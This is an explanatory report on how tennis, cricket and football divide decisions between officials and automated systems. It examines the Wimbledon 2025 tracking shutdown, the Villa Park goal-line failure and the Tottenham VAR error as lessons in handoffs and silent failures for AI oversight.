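# What automated sports officiating shows about handing decisions between people and machines in AI oversight

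## How do officials and machines divide decisions in tennis, football and cricket?

Automated officiating is the use of cameras, microphones and software to make or check the decisions of sports officials. Wimbledon introduced the first electronic line-calling aid in tennis in 1980, and since 2006 professional players have been able to challenge a human call using a ball-tracking system. Cricket and football developed their own arrangements over the following decade. In each sport, the rule-makers had to specify in writing which decisions a machine may make by itself, which it may only inform, and who can change a ruling afterwards. People who supervise artificial intelligence (AI) systems face similar questions, but mostly lack the two decades of practice that these sports have had.

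In this report, a handoff is the point at which a decision, or the information needed for it, passes between a machine and a person or between two people. An override replaces a decision that a person or machine has already made, and requires the authority to do so.

### The decisions themselves

In tennis, a ball is in if any part of it touches the line, so an out call means the whole ball landed beyond the line's outer edge. A serve has to land in the service box diagonally opposite the server. If it misses, the call is "fault", and two faults in a row lose the point. Traditionally, up to nine line umpires make these calls, each watching particular lines, while a chair umpire runs the match and may correct a line umpire's clear mistake.

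A football referee works with two assistants on the touchlines. A goal counts only when the whole ball has crossed the goal line between the posts and under the bar, and an assistant who is keeping level with the defence may not be able to see this. An attacker is in an offside position if, when a team-mate plays the ball, any part of the attacker's head, body or feet is in the opponents' half and nearer to the goal line than both the ball and the second-last opponent. The referee penalises this only if the attacker then becomes involved, for instance by playing the ball or blocking the goalkeeper's view. Tracking can therefore help establish whether the attacker was in an offside position, but the referee still has to judge whether the attacker became involved.

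In cricket, a bowler delivers the ball, normally bouncing it once, at a batter who stands in front of a wicket, which is three upright stumps with two small bails resting on top. If the ball hits the wicket, the batter is out. Since a batter could prevent this by standing in the way, the Laws include leg before wicket (lbw), which makes the batter out if the ball strikes the body, usually a padded leg, and would otherwise have hit the wicket. This applies only if the delivery is fair, the ball does not touch the bat first, and it does not bounce outside the stumps on the leg side, the side where the batter's legs are. The ball must also strike the batter in line with the stumps, unless the batter makes no genuine attempt to play it.

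In a caught-behind decision, the wicketkeeper has caught the ball behind the batter, and the umpire has to decide whether it brushed the edge of the bat first. The umpire is about 20 metres away, and the contact can be very faint.

### From sensor to ruling

Hawk-Eye is a camera system and also the company that supplies it. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2026) describes six to ten linked television cameras around a tennis court. The system locates the ball by triangulation. One camera image shows only that the ball is somewhere along a straight line from the lens. A second camera in a known position gives another line, and the ball is where the two cross. Software repeats this for each frame, joins the positions into a three-dimensional path and works out where the path met the ground. Additional cameras cover for a view that a player blocks and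 reduce the effect of small errors in any one image.

A tennis ball flattens and slides during a bounce, which lasts less than a hundredth of a second, as the ELC (electronic line calling) Authorisation Body's *Electronic Line-Calling Systems* (2026) explains. The software therefore has to estimate the ball's footprint, which is larger for a fast ball than for a slow one. The Authorisation Body certifies the systems, and for the top level it is a joint committee of the sport's world federation, the two professional tours and the four major tournaments.

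Hawk-Eye reports an average error of 3.6 mm, against a ball diameter of 67 mm. Because an average can be low even when some errors are large, the certification standard allows an average discrepancy of no more than 5 mm on any single line and a maximum of 10 mm for any one bounce. When the International Tennis Federation (ITF) examined Hawk-Eye in December 2004, its staff fired balls at the lines and filmed the bounces at 2,000 frames a second, which let them locate each bounce to within 0.9 mm, according to the ITF's *Line Calling* (2021).

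The ELC Authorisation Body's standard covers accuracy on the balls a system tracks and also limits missed or wrong calls. The limit is one in 120 hours of operation for a system that reviews human calls and one in 12 hours for a system that makes every call live. If a match lasts two and a half hours, a live system could miss or miscall a ball about once every five matches and still pass.

People still help run live electronic line calling in tennis, though spectators rarely see them. Before each serve, an operator, usually employed by the supplier, selects the correct service box and starts the tracking. *Working with Electronic Line Calling* (2024), from the LTA, British tennis's governing body, warns that a quick underarm serve can catch the operator unprepared. It also tells officials that, apart from operator error, "there are no incorrect calls during the match" with live calling. The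 certification limits are a better guide because they also allow for wrong calls by the system.

A Review Official, whose duties are in the ITF's procedures for officials (2025), sits beside the operators. In a challenge match, the Review Official identifies which bounce the player wants to see. In a match with live calling, the Review Official watches the baseline cameras, presses a button for foot faults, and can stop a rally on discovering that the system failed to call an earlier ball out. If the picture shows the ball out but the caption reads "IN", the Review Official asks the operator for the measured distance, which settles the call. Other suppliers' systems also keep people involved in a similar way. According to the ITF's *Player Analysis Technology Approval Report* (2025), Rigour, a rival to Hawk-Eye, feeds eight cameras into four servers, and its operators talk by radio with the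 chair umpire to control what the stadium screens show.

Cricket uses the same kind of tracking for a harder problem. An lbw ruling depends on whether the ball would have hit the wicket if the batter's leg had not stopped it. The system measures the ball's path from the bowler's hand to the bounce and from the bounce to the leg, then extends the second part to the wicket. The second part matters most because the bounce changes the ball's speed and direction in ways that cannot be predicted from the earlier flight. If the ball travels only a short distance between the bounce and the leg, the software has little data from which to project the path.

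The International Cricket Council (ICC), the sport's world governing body, accounts for this weakness in its rules. An earlier edition of *Men's Test Match Appendix D Decision Review System (DRS)*, the ICC's protocol for Test matches (five-day internationals), lets a not-out decision stand, whatever the projection shows, if the ball struck the batter three metres or more from the stumps. The decision also stands at between 2.5 and 3 metres if the ball had travelled less than 40 cm since bouncing. When the ball hits the batter without bouncing, the system projects only its direction, displayed from above, and the umpire judges the height. The protocol contains no error figure for the prediction. To allow for doubt, the on-field decision stands when the tracking result falls inside a set margin, a rule called umpire's call.

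Edge detection for caught-behind decisions uses microphones in the stumps to record the ball passing the bat, and software lines up the sound trace with the video frames. A sharp spike in the frame where ball and bat are closest suggests contact. The bat can also make a noise by hitting the pad or the ground, so someone has to look at the pictures and decide what caused the spike. The ICC has approved two such products, Real-Time Snickometer and UltraEdge. It has also approved Hot Spot, which uses heat-sensitive cameras to detect the warm mark left by friction, but none of the three products outputs a decision on whether the batter is out.

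In football, goal-line technology is the system most like those used in tennis. Several cameras follow the ball around each goal (Hawk-Eye's version uses seven). Only if the software finds that the whole ball has crossed the line does it send a signal, within a second, to the referee's watch, which vibrates and displays "goal".

Semi-automated offside technology tracks players' bodies as well as the ball. At the 2022 men's World Cup, FIFA, football's world governing body, used twelve cameras under the stadium roof to locate up to 29 points on each player 50 times a second. A sensor inside the ball sampled 500 times a second to identify when it was kicked. A player sprinting at eight metres a second covers 16 cm in a fiftieth of a second but less than 2 cm in a five-hundredth, so an error in the timing of the kick can matter more than a small error in the position of a foot. The system is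 called semi-automated because the software proposes the kick moment and the offside line, and a video official checks both before advising the referee.

### Who decides, and who can change it

Rule-makers can give the same technology different amounts of authority. The LTA tells its officials that tennis's live and challenge versions of Hawk-Eye are "exactly the same system". In both, the software tracks every ball and registers every wrong call. The live version sends the result straight to the court, while in the challenge version the result has no effect until a player challenges a call. Across the three sports, rule-makers have chosen four ways to divide decisions between officials and machines.

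| Division of authority | Who decides first | Who triggers a review | Who has the last word | If the system is down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The machine rules live: ELC in tennis, goal-line technology in football | The system | Usually nobody. In tennis a player may stop and ask to see a call, and the Review Official may halt a rally | Tennis: the system on in or out, the chair umpire on what follows. Football: formally the referee | Tennis: play stops and the tournament referee chooses how to continue. Football: the officials judge by eye |
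| The machine rules on appeal: tennis challenges since 2006 | A line umpire, or the chair umpire by correcting one | A player | The system, with no further appeal | The original call stands |
| The machine supplies evidence to a human reviewer: cricket's Decision Review System (DRS) | The on-field umpire | The batter or the fielding captain; for some decisions the umpire | The on-field umpire, acting on the third umpire's findings; the third umpire when an umpire refers a run-out | The third umpire reports the failure and passes on whatever evidence remains |
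| A human reviewer advises a human referee: football's video assistant referee (VAR) | The referee | The VAR recommends, or the referee asks | The referee | The referee's decision stands and the match remains valid |

A few of these entries need qualifying. In tennis, the system decides only where the ball landed. If it shows that a ball called "out" was in, the call has already stopped the rally. As Almog and colleagues explain, the chair umpire then has to judge whether the call hindered the players and either award the point or have it replayed, and that judgment is open to dispute.

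When live calling fails in tennis, no official is watching the lines, so the ITF requires the match to stop. The tournament referee may wait for a repair, move the match to another court, bring in line umpires if any are available, or tell the chair umpire to call every line alone. At the top level of certification, a backup should restore live calling within five minutes. A system failure during a challenge matters less because an official has already made a call that can stand.

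Cricket's protocol involves more people than tennis's or football's. The third umpire sits away from the field with the replays and sensor evidence. In an lbw review, this official first checks that the delivery was fair, then looks for a touch of the bat, and only then receives the tracking result, which shows where the ball bounced, where it struck the batter, and whether it would have hit the wicket. *Decision Review System* (2026), the England and Wales Cricket Board's rulebook for its own matches, forbids the third umpire to answer in likelihoods or probabilities. A third umpire who lacks a high degree of confidence must report that the replays are inconclusive, and the on-field decision stands.

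Formally, the on-field umpire then makes a fresh decision, using this information together with their own "recollection and opinion of the original incident". But the rules fix in advance which tracking results overturn which decisions, so for lbw the umpire mostly announces an outcome that the measurement and the rules have already determined.

For run-outs, where a fielder breaks the wicket before a running batter reaches safety, the on-field umpire may refer the decision to the third umpire, who decides it outright and shows a red light for out or a green one for not out. If the third umpire is temporarily unable to respond, a white light stays on at grounds that have one, and the on-field umpire makes the decision. The ECB bars ball tracking and edge detection from these umpire-initiated reviews, even when the broadcaster is using both. For player reviews, it also appoints support technicians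 who are independent of the equipment supplier to help the third umpire and protect the integrity of the process.

In football, the video assistant referee (VAR) reviews footage but cannot make the decision. The referee must first rule as if there were no VAR. The VAR then checks the incident and may recommend a change only for a "clear and obvious error" or a "serious missed incident", and only in match-changing categories such as goals, penalties and red cards. The referee normally reviews matters of judgement on a pitchside screen, but can accept the VAR's information on factual matters, such as an offside position, without going to the screen. The referee makes the final decision in both cases, but one who accepts a measured offside line has about as little discretion as a cricket umpire given an lbw review result.

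### Adoption up to the 2026 season

The first technical aids helped with only a few kinds of decision. Cyclops, used at Wimbledon in 1980, judged only whether a serve was long, using infrared beams. Cricket gave its third umpire television replays in 1992, for run-outs and similar decisions. Ball tracking came into tennis officiating after the ITF and the two professional tours agreed a testing protocol in November 2003. According to the ITF, they approved Hawk-Eye in October 2005, and the Hopman Cup, a mixed team event, used it in January 2006. Players on the men's tour could challenge calls from March 2006, starting in Key Biscayne, Florida, and the US Open followed within months.

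Cricket tried player reviews in a 2008 Test series between Sri Lanka and India and launched DRS formally in 2009. Football's rule-making body, the International Football Association Board (IFAB), approved goal-line technology in 2012 and began VAR trials in 2016. The men's World Cup first used VAR in 2018 and semi-automated offside in 2022.

Tennis went further, from correcting line umpires to replacing them. The men's tour first tried live electronic calling at a 2017 event in Milan for younger players. Hawk-Eye's live version completed its evaluation in June 2020, and more tournaments adopted it during the Covid-19 pandemic. The Australian Open switched in 2021. The US Open switched in 2022 according to the WTA, which runs the women's tour, although other accounts say 2021. The ATP (2023), which runs the men's tour, committed all its tournaments to live calling from 2025, including those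 on clay. Wimbledon also dropped its line judges in 2025 and installed more than 450 cameras across 18 courts, according to RNZ's *I prefer line umpires, says Khachanov, after another Wimbledon error* (2025).

That leaves the French Open as the only major tournament with line judges. In the autumn of 2025, the French federation decided to keep them for another year, saying that its officials had delivered a high standard (RNZ, 2025). The tournament's director, Amélie Mauresmo, gave a different reason during the 2026 event. She told reporters that the clay-court events in the preceding weeks had shown that the system's reliability "is not absolute" (San Mateo Daily Journal). The French Open is played on clay, where the ball leaves a mark that the chair umpire can inspect, so its officials have a source of evidence that the other majors lack. Lower levels of the sport also still use line umpires,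 and the ITF's procedures still provide for them.

The US Open made a smaller change in 2026, when it put red lights on the net posts of its two largest courts to accompany fault and out calls (Dickson, 2026, *US Open's new red-light system enhances service fault and out calls*). The calls are made as before, but people can now see them as well as hear them.

Football expanded the VAR's powers for the 2026–27 season. Under the IFAB's *Law changes 2026/27* (2026), the VAR may now review a red card that results from a clearly incorrect second yellow card, but cannot recommend a second yellow that the referee failed to show. The VAR may also correct a card shown to the wrong player, even when the real offender is on the other team. Competitions may let the VAR correct a wrongly awarded corner kick if this can be done immediately and without delaying the restart. Football365's *More VAR, fewer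 tactical timeouts and advert breaks among law changes* lists one more addition, for fouls that players commit just before a corner or free kick.

The new Laws took effect on 1 July 2026, or earlier for competitions that began before then. They also name the technologies that a competition may use to help the referee, which the IFAB says is meant to stop match officials from using technology unofficially. According to the IFAB's *Circular 32*, the members have agreed to review the whole VAR protocol ten years after its introduction, so a wider revision may follow.

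### Why sport is useful evidence

Officials are worth studying mainly because their calls can usually be checked afterwards. Almog and colleagues contrast them with judges who decide whether to release defendants before trial. To call a release a mistake, a researcher must weigh the risk of release against the drawbacks of detention. Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if free, and the judge may know something that an algorithm does not. Whether a line call is right depends only on where the ball landed. Hawk-Eye records every bounce, so researchers can also count the errors that nobody challenged. At some tournaments the cameras were running before players could challenge calls, which lets researchers compare officials with and without review.

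This advantage varies across the sports. Almog and colleagues treat Hawk-Eye's readings as the truth, but given its average error, that is reasonable for a ball 15 mm out and doubtful for one 2 mm out. In an lbw decision the ball never reached the wicket, so a prediction can only be compared with another prediction. No instrument can judge most football fouls, so a study of whether the referee was right has to rely on the opinion of other experts.

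Sport also puts its handoffs in writing, often in detail. The English cricket rules give a player 15 seconds to ask for a review, and the umpire gives a prompt after ten. The on-field umpire must then tell the third umpire that a player has requested a review, which kind of dismissal the on-field umpire considered, what the decision was and, for lbw, whether the batter made a genuine attempt to play the ball. If the on-field umpire doesn't mention this last point, the third umpire must assume a genuine attempt. Rules this exact allow an outsider to tell whether a bad outcome came from someone breaking the procedure or from the procedure itself.

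Finally, failures happen in front of cameras and crowds, so they are hard to hide. When Wimbledon's system called "fault" in the middle of a rally in July 2025, the All England Club, which runs the tournament, publicly explained the cause the same day. A ball kid had still been crossing the court when the server began his motion, and the system had not detected the start of the point, RNZ reported. However, the club had chosen the system itself, so its explanation is weaker evidence than an independent inquiry would be.

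## What happens when the system stops working and nobody is told?

On 6 July 2025, Wimbledon's line-calling system failed on Centre Court without a sound. Two days later, the system called "fault" in the middle of a rally, and everyone on court heard the mistake. The first was a silent failure, in which a system gives no output and the people relying on it take the silence for a normal result.

Live line calling announces only the balls that land out, so players and umpires treat silence as a call of "in". Goal-line technology likewise signals only goals. Announcing only the "out" balls is sensible because most shots in a rally land in, and a voice confirming each one would be a nuisance. But silence can also mean that the system is not working, and the people on court cannot tell from the silence alone which it means.

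### Three missed calls on Centre Court

Russia's Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova was serving to Britain's Sonay Kartal at 4–4 in the first set of their fourth-round match. She had saved two break points and held game point, according to the WTA's *Pavlyuchenkova overcomes Kartal to make Wimbledon quarters* (2025). Kartal hit a backhand well beyond the baseline, but no call came. Pavlyuchenkova tried to play the ball, then stopped, and chair umpire Nico Helwerth halted play. *Tennis-Wimbledon reaffirms faith in technology as umpire in line-calling storm rests* (Sridhar, 2025) reported that an automated voice called "STOP STOP".

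Helwerth told the crowd that he would check whether the system was running, "because there was no audio call". After a telephone call, he announced that the system had been unable to track the last point and ordered a replay. Pavlyuchenkova missed a forehand on the replayed point and lost the game soon afterwards. Kartal then served for the set and reached set point, but Pavlyuchenkova saved it and won the match 7–6, 6–4.

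Helwerth could have ruled on the ball himself. Under the rule for a missed call, quoted in BBC's *'Human error'*, the chair umpire makes the call and orders a replay only if unable to tell whether the ball was in or out. Pavlyuchenkova said Helwerth told her after the match that he, too, had seen the ball land out, but Sally Bolton, the All England Club's chief executive, assumed he "felt he had not seen it properly".

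The club's account of the failure changed within hours. It first said that, because of an operator's error, "the system was deactivated on the point in question" (Associated Press, 2025). Later that day, it said that the operators had switched off tracking on part of the server's side of the court for a whole game, and that the system had missed three calls there (Sky Sports, *Wimbledon officials apologise to players after line-calling technology turned off in malfunction*, 2025). Helwerth had made the first two himself, without knowing that tracking was off, and the third was Kartal's backhand.

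Bolton added on the Monday that operators shut the system down between matches and that someone had accidentally shut it down during this one. She declined to say who, or exactly how it happened, according to KSL's *Wimbledon blames human error for a mistake by the tech* (2025).

The correction matters because a failure lasting one point is hard to catch. This one lasted a game, and the umpire had already called two balls out after the system missed them. The certification limit is one error in 12 hours. If a system at that limit missed balls at random, the chance of two misses in a ten-minute game would be about one in 10,000, so the second miss was strong evidence of a fault affecting more than one ball.

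However, Helwerth's calls kept the score correct, so neither player had a reason to complain until the third miss. The failure was also only partial. Pavlyuchenkova's serves landed at the other end of the court, where the system was presumably still calling faults, so the automated voice may not have stopped completely.

The ITF's *Duties and Procedures for Officials* (2025) makes the Review Official responsible for monitoring the system's status and contacting the chair umpire immediately if live calling stops working. Bolton said that the Review Official and the Hawk-Eye official should both have told Helwerth. The rule that a match must stop when live calling fails is useful only if one of these people notices the failure and tells the chair umpire.

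### The goal at Villa Park

Aston Villa played Sheffield United at Villa Park on 17 June 2020, in the first Premier League match after the league's pandemic suspension. In the 42nd minute, Sheffield United's Oliver Norwood took a free kick. The Villa goalkeeper, Ørjan Nyland, caught the ball, collided with his team-mate Keinan Davis and carried it over his own goal line. Replays showed the ball clearly over the line, but the referee, Michael Oliver, received no signal on his watch or in his earpiece. He did not award a goal, and the match ended 0–0.

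Hawk-Eye said the goalkeeper, a defender and the goalpost had blocked the view of all seven cameras around the goal. The software therefore had no ball position to compare with the line. The company said it had never seen this level of obstruction in more than 9,000 earlier matches, according to the Premier League's *MW30 VAR review*.

If the system fails once in about 9,000 matches, a league that plays 380 matches a season would expect a failure roughly every 24 years. But few matches include the situation in which it failed, with the ball on the goal line underneath several players, so this rate is a poor guide to how often the system works then.

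Sky Sports' *Sheffield United 'ghost goal'* reported that the VAR, Paul Tierney, could have checked the replays but did not. In a statement printed by Trusted Reviews, PGMOL (now Pro Ref), which runs professional refereeing in England, confirmed that the protocol allowed a check. It said the VAR did not intervene because the on-field officials "did not receive a signal", and because of "the unique nature of that".

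Play continued for 69 seconds before the next stoppage, according to NBC Sports' *Statement on Aston Villa v Sheffield United VAR, Goal Decision System error*. Sports Mole noted that Tierney, the VAR, could have intervened before Villa took the free kick that began a new passage of play. The PA news agency's *Why were Blades’ celebrations cut short by technology?* also attributed the VAR's inaction to the missing signal, but added that no review was possible because play had continued. PGMOL's statement did not mention this second reason.

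VARs check every goal that a referee awards. If the watch had wrongly signalled a goal, Tierney would have checked it routinely. With no signal there was no goal to check, so a review depended on him becoming suspicious. PGMOL nevertheless decided against requiring VARs to check goal-line incidents in future. The PA news agency also thought VARs were unlikely to start questioning the technology routinely, since people in the league saw the incident as a "perfect storm". If such a failure is very rare, this is a reasonable way to avoid interruptions, but a VAR can look at a replay without stopping play.

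### How much silence tells an official

Suppose an official thinks the ball is as likely to have crossed the line as not, and the system gives no signal. If the system misses one goal in a thousand and never signals a false one, the chance that the ball crossed drops to about one in a thousand. If players block the cameras' view of the ball in half of such incidents, the chance is one in three. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why an official who relies on the system's average reliability can misjudge a particular incident. At Villa Park, there were visible reasons to doubt that the cameras had a clear view.

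The players who blocked the cameras may also have blocked the view of the officials near the goal. The assistant referee did not flag anything, which Sky Sports took as a sign that he had no clear view either. The television replays were a better check because they came from unblocked angles.

After both incidents, the organisations defended the technology. The All England Club said that the system "was working optimally" when the operators switched it off, and Hawk-Eye said that its goal-line system had "remained functional throughout" the match. Both statements may be true of the cameras and software, but an official needs to know whether the system can judge the next ball.

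Tests before a match cannot ensure that the system keeps working during it. The officials at Villa Park had confirmed before kick-off that goal-line technology was working. In tennis, the Review Official has to confirm before play that all systems are operational, and runs a test review during the warm-up. Neither check can rule out someone pressing a switch an hour later, or players falling in front of the cameras.

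A failure that produces a wrong call is often easier to notice. During a doubles match at Delray Beach, Florida, in 2021, the system called a ball out that was clearly in, according to the tennis news site Open Court (2024). The umpire, Fergus Murphy, overruled it and radioed the operators to check that they had set the system to doubles, which uses a wider court. Murphy could hear that the call contradicted what he had seen, and he had an obvious person to contact.

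The 2018 final of Australia's A-League, between Newcastle Jets and Melbourne Victory, is a less clear example. According to Football Federation Australia's statement, FFA (2018), software supplying broadcast pictures to the VAR partly failed 30 seconds before Victory scored in the ninth minute, and the VAR lost the views he needed to judge offside. The views returned some minutes after the goal, but play had already restarted, so the goal stood.

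Unlike Tierney, a VAR without pictures can presumably tell that something is wrong. But the FFA did not say when this VAR noticed or whether he warned the referee. The broadcaster's feed took a separate route and kept working. The VAR therefore needed either access to that feed or a referee who knew to delay the restart.

### The missing fallback

From 2007 to 2024, Wimbledon had line judges on court and let players challenge their calls electronically. It dropped both in 2025, and officials did not use video replays for line calls either. The only fallback on court was Helwerth's view of the ball.

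Human line umpires also had a way to report that they could not make a call. The ITF requires a line umpire who cannot see a ball land to signal "unsighted" promptly, so the chair umpire knows not to treat the line umpire's silence as "in". Helwerth received no equivalent signal when tracking was off.

In a longer breakdown, a tournament that no longer hires line umpires is unlikely to have enough of them ready to step in. At the 2024 event in Montreal, Open Court's reporter met several former line umpires who were volunteering as ushers or in other jobs. The reporter also questioned how small tournaments would keep finding officials, since many officials had worked at them for little or no pay in the hope of a week or two at a big event. If those officials stop, fewer trained people will be available in a breakdown.

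The chair umpire is still there but may be out of practice. Several umpires told Open Court that they had lost the habit of being ready to overrule a call, because live calling almost never required it. Their accounts are anonymous, so they cannot show how common the problem is.

In at least one case, in Cincinnati in August 2024, the system failed to call a Brandon Nakashima forehand out, and the rally continued until a "Stop, Stop" call. The umpire, Greg Allensworth, admitted to Nakashima's opponent, Taylor Fritz, that he had thought the ball was out. A replay showed that it was, but Allensworth followed the rules of the time and had the players repeat the point.

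Something similar had happened to Frances Tiafoe in Montreal the week before. The umpire, Mohamed Lahyani, learned by radio that an uncalled return by Tiafoe's opponent had gone out, and he too ordered a replay. Tiafoe double-faulted on the replayed point and eventually lost the set.

The men's tour changed its protocol on 15 August 2024 so that a late "out" call stands if the Review Official establishes during a rally that an earlier ball was out. This would have given Fritz his point but would not have helped Pavlyuchenkova, because the Review Official needs tracking data to confirm that a ball was out. The ITF's version of the rule explicitly accepts a late "out" call only if the Review Official confirms that the system was working correctly.

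### Removing the off switch

A few hours after Bolton spoke to reporters, the club announced that Hawk-Eye's operators could no longer switch off ball tracking by hand. It said the error "cannot now be repeated". For this mistake, removing the manual control is a stronger remedy than retraining the operators, because it works even when an operator is distracted.

Bolton also rejected a return to line judges, saying, "We needed the system to be active." But tracking can also fail because a camera or computer breaks down, or because an operator starts tracking a serve late. The mid-rally "fault" came the day after the announcement, when the system had not detected the start of the point. The change to the switch would not prevent any of these failures or tell the umpire that one had happened.

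The change also removed a control that operators might have good reason to use, such as when a system makes random "out" calls, which the ELC Authorisation Body lists as a fault. The club did not explain how staff would now stop a faulty system, or how they would shut tracking down between matches. They may have another method, such as muting the calls, but someone could also use that by mistake.

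A narrower fix would have been to lock the switch during a match unless a second official agreed to release it. The system could also have alerted the umpire whenever tracking stopped, whatever the cause. Officials could still have used the switch, but the umpire would have known to call the lines.

Wimbledon's changes for 2026 dealt mainly with other complaints. Players on six courts can now ask for a video review of certain judgements by the chair umpire, such as whether a ball bounced twice, but not of electronic line calls, according to Reuters' *Wimbledon to introduce video review technology* (2026). Pavlyuchenkova had called for video checks after her match, but the new review excludes the kind of decision that had cost her the game.

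The club also began to show "out" and "fault" on every court's scoreboard after spectators said they had struggled to hear the automated voice. Sky Sports' *Wimbledon* lists this among the changes. The display helps when a crowd drowns out a call or a loudspeaker breaks. But if tracking is off, the scoreboard shows no call, just as when the ball is in.

The four major tournaments' *Grand Slam Rulebook* (2026) still makes the Review Official responsible for warning the umpire. The official must monitor the review system, report any malfunction immediately to the chair umpire and tournament referee, and tell them when the system is working again and has passed a test. This duty is clear, but the ITF's equivalent was also clear in 2025.

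### A signal that the system is working

A status signal is a message that a system sends at fixed intervals, perhaps every second, while it is working. The receiving device raises an alarm when a message does not arrive. The alarm therefore works even when the system has lost power and cannot report its own failure.

The ELC Authorisation Body's January 2026 standard requires something close to this. At the top level, a system that replaces line umpires must let the chair umpire monitor its status without interfering with officiating. All systems should also have built-in diagnostic tests. However, the standard does not specify how quickly a warning must reach the umpire, or whether it must identify a failure on only part of the court. Whatever display Helwerth had in July 2025 did not make him aware that tracking was off.

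According to the standard's fault log, the umpire can also make calls using a light on the panel if the sound fails. The light is a second way to receive an "out" call, so it would presumably have stayed dark for Kartal's backhand.

A status signal for each section of Centre Court could have warned Helwerth as soon as tracking stopped. The ITF's procedures would have required him to stop the match, and the operators could have switched tracking back on before Kartal hit the backhand. A single light for the whole system might have stayed green, because tracking was off on only part of the court.

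At Villa Park, too, a light showing that the system was switched on would have stayed green. A message that the software could not locate the ball would have been useful, because it would have given the VAR a specific reason to look at the replay. He would have had about a minute to do so.

Such a warning would need limits, because players often block the view of the ball in a crowded goalmouth, and a VAR who gets a warning at every corner may begin to ignore them. The software could send a warning only when it loses track of the ball very close to the goal line. Someone would have to choose that distance by testing it on recorded matches, since the software could miss real goals if the distance were too small and would send too many warnings if it were too large.

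In the A-League final, the referee was the person who most needed to be told that the VAR had no pictures, because he could then have considered holding up the restart. But the pictures took some minutes to return, so the competition would also have needed a rule on how long to wait or a way to show the VAR the broadcaster's feed.

If tracking is off but every ball in that area lands in, no call is needed and nobody notices the failure during the match. The ELC Authorisation Body looks for such failures afterwards by comparing the supplier's list of bounces with match video. It counts any bounce the system failed to detect as a missed call, even if the ball landed in.

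Auditors of a top-level system start with two matches. If they find two missing or incorrect bounces, the system fails the audit. If they find one, they examine two more matches. But before the auditors choose matches, the supplier may name those for which the data are unavailable or unsuitable. These could include a match in which tracking stopped, and the audit would then miss the failure too.

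## How can a correct measurement still produce a wrong decision?

At Wimbledon and Villa Park, the systems gave officials no measurement of the ball in question. In two other Premier League matches, the video officials had a correct measurement, but the final decision was still wrong. At Tottenham in 2023, the VAR found that a Liverpool goalscorer was onside, but the goal remained disallowed. At Old Trafford in 2026, tracking showed that Manchester City's goalscorer was onside, but the referee awarded a goal that he should have disallowed because of another player.

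### Two officials, each with half the facts

On 30 September 2023, Liverpool's Luis Díaz put the ball in Tottenham's net and an assistant referee flagged him offside. The VAR, Darren England, checked the decision with an assistant VAR, Dan Cook, and a replay operator. Liverpool lost the match 2–1. PGMOL released the audio a few days later, and the BBC's *Every word of the VAR audio* transcribes it.

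The Premier League did not yet use semi-automated offside technology, so England and the operator measured Díaz's position by hand. England asked for the kick point, the video frame in which the team-mate plays the ball. The operator then drew a line across the pitch at the left boot of the last defender in front of the goalkeeper. Video officials usually need a second line to mark the attacker, but Díaz was clearly onside without one. According to PGMOL's account in the Premier League's *PGMOL release VAR audio from Spurs v Liverpool*, the frame and the line's position were both correct.

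England then told the referee, "Check complete, check complete. That's fine, perfect." The referee thanked him and praised the "good process", and play restarted with a free kick for the offside.

"Check complete" means that the VAR recommends no change. PGMOL said that England had lost sight of the on-field decision, and he seems to have believed that the officials had given a goal. His message would have been correct if they had, but they had given offside, so he confirmed their mistake.

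To choose the right message, England needed to know both where Díaz was and what the officials had decided. "Check complete" only worked if he and the referee had the same original decision in mind. If England had stated the ruling, such as "onside, award the goal", the referee would have known to change the decision, even though England was mistaken about the original one.

Nobody says "onside" or "goal" before the restart in the transcripts published by the BBC, ITV (*VAR audio shows where Liverpool offside decision goes wrong*) or NBC Sports (*Premier League release audio recordings of VAR reviewing Luis Diaz goal*). NBC Sports also noted that the referee hears only what the video officials say directly to him. The referee therefore knew only the original decision, and England, who knew the measurement, had forgotten what that decision was.

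The order of events may have contributed to the mistake. In all three transcripts, England says "possible offside" before an assistant referee announces that play is coming back for it. England may have started by checking whether to disallow a goal, and kept that question in mind after the officials had disallowed it. PGMOL did not address this possibility, and attributed the mistake to "a lapse of concentration and loss of focus".

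### A few seconds too late

The replay operator was the first to notice the mistake. Just after the restart, he said that the on-field decision had been offside and asked, "Are you happy with this?" Cook answered, "Yeah". When the operator asked again, Cook told England that it was wrong. The operator then said directly that the image showed Díaz onside.

Someone in PGMOL's operations room, whom the others call Oli, had also noticed the mistake. The operator repeatedly passed on Oli's instruction to delay the game, but England replied that play had restarted and he couldn't do anything. At one point England called "Oli?" and the fourth official, who was at the stadium, answered "Yeah?" Nobody told him about the mistake, and PGMOL confirmed that the officials at the ground did not hear of it during the match.

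England and Cook had read the rules correctly. Under the Laws of the Game, a referee may not change a restart decision after play has restarted. The VAR protocol in force at the time made exceptions only for mistaken identity and for certain sending-off offences, such as violent conduct. Under the same protocol, reviewing something outside its scope would not normally invalidate a match. Stopping play would have broken the protocol, but the result would probably have stood.

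A fixed limit has a good justification. After a restart, a team may score or a player may be injured or sent off, and officials who then corrected an earlier decision would have to decide how much of this to undo. Without a limit, a team could also keep demanding corrections to decisions from much earlier in the match.

But the limit depends on whether play has restarted, not on how much play a correction would erase. At Villa Park, the VAR could have cancelled more than a minute of play. At Tottenham, the video officials noticed their mistake within seconds of the free kick, but could no longer correct it because play had restarted. Football could allow a correction until the next stoppage, or for ten seconds after a restart, though officials would then need a rule for a goal scored in those ten seconds.

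The message that contained England's mistake also cleared the referee to restart play. When Cook and the operator heard it, they had no time to object before the chance to correct the mistake passed. A check before the message would have given them that time.

### Repeating the decision back

PGMOL said it would remind video officials never to sacrifice accuracy for efficiency, and would write a new communication protocol to make clear what the on-field decision was. The VAR would also have to confirm the outcome with the assistant VAR before giving it to the referee. The Jersey Evening Post reported that new guidelines were in place for the next round of matches.

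The reminder about accuracy has little to do with what went wrong, since England's measurement was accurate, but it might help if it makes officials pause before they speak. PGMOL also agreed with the Football Association to review its policy on officials taking matches abroad, after reports that England and Cook had worked in the United Arab Emirates two days earlier. Tiredness could have caused the lapse of concentration, but PGMOL did not say that it did.

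The Premier League went further than PGMOL, telling ITV there were "not only human errors but systemic weaknesses in the VAR process". The audio supports the league's view. England's lapse led to a wrong result because the usual wording did not include the ruling, the referee could not hear the discussion, and play restarted at once. Another tired or distracted VAR could have made the same mistake.

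Readback means repeating a message to its sender so that both can check that they understand it the same way. For example, a pilot who receives a clearance from an air traffic controller repeats its important parts, and the controller has to listen and correct any error. If the pilot just said "thanks", the controller would know only that the pilot had heard something.

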